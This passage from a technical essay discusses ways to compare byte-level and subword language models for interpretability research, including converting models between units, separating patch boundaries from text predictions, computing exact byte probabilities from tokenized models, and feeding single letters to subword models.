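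Converting a model in the opposite direction, from bytes to subwords, would test whether a model's starting unit or its final unit matters more. If the two models that started on subwords had similar scores, and the two that started on bytes also resembled each other but differed from the first pair, the layers would be keeping what they learned first.

### Conversions that change more of the model

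In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted models in two stages, with a useful intermediate version after the first. They placed the transformer layers of Llama 3.2 3B inside an H-Net and trained the combined model on 30 billion bytes. This intermediate version read bytes but still predicted tokens through Llama's output layer. They then trained it with a new decoder on another 95 billion bytes, after which it also output bytes.

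Its average benchmark score was 1.26 points below Llama's after the first stage and 2.91 points below after the second. A researcher could score the interpretability of all three versions to see whether a change appears when the model starts reading bytes or when it starts writing them. The versions also differ in how much training they received, so each would need a subword control. Bao and colleagues say they have released their code and trained models.

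Both Bolmo and this model group bytes into patches before the main layers. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted the subword model Qwen3.8-27B into a flat byte model. They deleted every token longer than one byte, which shrank the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, including special symbols. They left all other weights unchanged, then trained the whole language model on bytes. The layers that used to process " bread" at one position now process it at six.

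This leaves more of the reading of letters to the kept layers, so they are a better test of byte input than Bolmo's. But they also inherit much from their earlier training. The model scored 4.43 bits per byte on English before any further training, and 0.58 after 100 training steps, or about 55 million bytes of text. Learning to read from scratch would take far longer, so the layers could probably already combine letters into words and only needed to adapt.

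The conversion took about 1,430 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Without step-by-step reasoning, the byte model did not differ detectably from its source on four of seven tests. It lost four to six points on a Chinese exam and on instruction following. Its score on CUTE, the spelling test, rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. Zhang and colleagues have not released the weights, so other researchers would have to repeat the conversion to examine the model's states.

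### Changing only where the text is cut

A byteified model may also let researchers study segmentation separately from the choice between bytes and subwords. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) proposes that a byte model's text predictions and its patch boundaries can change almost independently.

Bolmo's output layer shows what this means. Suppose that after " brea" it gives these probabilities:

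| | Patch ends after this byte | Patch continues |
|---|---|---|
| "d" | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| "k" | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Adding across each row gives the text prediction, 0.85 for "d" and 0.15 for "k". Adding down each column gives the boundary prediction, a 0.80 probability that the patch ends. The training goal could be to lower that probability to 0.20 while keeping the text prediction the same.

It is still a hypothesis that a network can do this without losing abilities. Haltiuk describes two experiments but doesn't report results. In one, a Bolmo model would learn another Bolmo model's text predictions while keeping its own boundaries. In the other, a model would learn new boundaries while training to reproduce its original text predictions. The preliminary measurements show that Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from those of its source tokenizer. This suggests that a model can easily learn a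 given set of boundaries, but not that it can exchange them for another set without losing abilities.

Haltiuk expects the second experiment to be harder than it sounds, because boundaries determine what the main layers receive. Results from *Bolmo* support this concern. After stage 1, when the main layers were still frozen, its developers tested a one-billion-parameter version whose boundary predictor could not look ahead. It averaged 58.0% on nine benchmarks with the tokenizer's exact boundaries, but 42.5% with its own, which were right at 96.0% of bytes. At that error rate, the predictor would make about three wrong decisions in the baker sentence.

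Layers that can adapt may perform much better. When the developers trained Bolmo 1B to use longer patches in stage 2, its performance declined gradually. But they did not hold its text predictions fixed, so this result doesn't settle the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, a researcher could start with one Bolmo model and train two copies to reproduce its text predictions. One would keep the tokenizer's boundaries and the other would cut every four bytes. Both would have 20 patches for the baker sentence, but the second copy's patches would often split words. Any difference in their interpretability scores would come from where they cut the text. A third copy with eight-byte patches could test the effect of patch length, though it would also use less computation per byte, and none of the three would be a flat byte model.

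### Converting predictions without changing the network

A researcher can also leave a subword model alone and convert only its predictions into bytes. The difficulty is that the same text can be the beginning of several token sequences. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose that the model gives "A" a probability of 0.4, "B" 0.5 and "AA" 0.1. Two tokens start with the byte A, so

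> P(first byte is A) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

To predict the byte after A, the researcher has to consider both tokens. If the token was "AA", the next byte is certainly A. If it was "A" and the text continues, the next byte must be B, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring As into "AA". Therefore

> P(second byte is A, given that the first is A) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

Prompting the model with the token "A" would produce a probability of 0 instead of 0.2. Phan and colleagues call such discrepancies tokenization bias.

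For longer texts, the same method adds up the probabilities of every token sequence that covers the text, including sequences whose last token extends past it. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Hello, worl". In GPT-2's vocabulary, 36,608 token sequences cover this string, but "Hello, world" alone has 98% of their total probability. If GPT-2 is given the usual tokens for "Hello, worl", the most likely result is "Hello, worlwide".

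The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Vieira and colleagues also offer an approximation that keeps only the most probable groups at each step. Its accuracy improves little beyond eight groups. Phan and colleagues instead reduce the work by ignoring any sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. Trained models give such sequences a small probability, so the result is exact only if the researcher sets those probabilities to zero.

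These methods are useful for matching the two models' behaviour. In the earlier " bread" example, they could show how the subword model's 6 bits of loss divide among the six bytes, so the researcher would not have to spread them evenly. The researcher could then compare the models at letters where both are equally certain.

Converted predictions can also serve as training targets. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) uses Vieira and colleagues' method to convert a teacher model's predictions into bytes. It adds a temporary byte output to a subword student, trains the student on the teacher's predictions, and then removes the output. In principle, researchers could similarly train a byte model on a subword model's predictions to bring the two models' abilities closer together. But Zhang and colleagues note that this study found consistent gains hard to obtain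 with models of one to eight billion parameters.

The conversion doesn't change the subword model's internal states. It still has one state per layer for " bread", and a sparse autoencoder trained on those states gets the same score before and after the conversion. A system can therefore predict text byte by byte and have the same internal features as a subword model. The prediction after "Hello, worl" also combines the model's outputs for several token sequences, so no single state corresponds to those letters.

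### Feeding letters to a subword model

The simplest within-model test is to give a subword model the same passage twice, once as its usual tokens and once as single letters. Many BPE vocabularies include every byte, so this often requires no changes to the model. Differences in training text, parameter count or starting weights can't explain the result, because both runs use the same trained weights.

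The main problem is that words split into letters are unlike the text the model trained on. If "bread" is one token in the vocabulary, the tokenizer never splits it into "b | r | e | a | d". Phan and colleagues prove that sequences the tokenizer would not produce have zero probability in correctly tokenized text. The model's states may therefore be hard to interpret because the input is unfamiliar, not because of a general property of letters.

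In the word-recovery study, feeding letters to subword models lowered their accuracy on science questions by 2 to 36 points, depending on the model. Qwen3.8-27B's 4.43 bits per byte before further training probably overstates this disruption, because that model also had to write single bytes. Zhang and colleagues use the figure only to check that they had shrunk the vocabulary correctly.

To control for unfamiliarity, a researcher can cut words into unusual pieces longer than one letter, such as "br | ead". If these pieces lower an interpretability score about as much as single letters do, unfamiliar input is the likely cause. The researcher should also train a separate sparse autoencoder on the states from each kind of input, because one trained only on normal tokens might reconstruct the letter states badly even if they had clear features of their own.

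A researcher can remove the unfamiliarity by training one model from the start on a mixture of passages, half cut into tokens and half into letters, and then giving it new passages in both forms. The same layers would process both forms, so the model might use many of the same features for both. Its scores on the two forms could then differ less than the scores of two models each trained on only one form.
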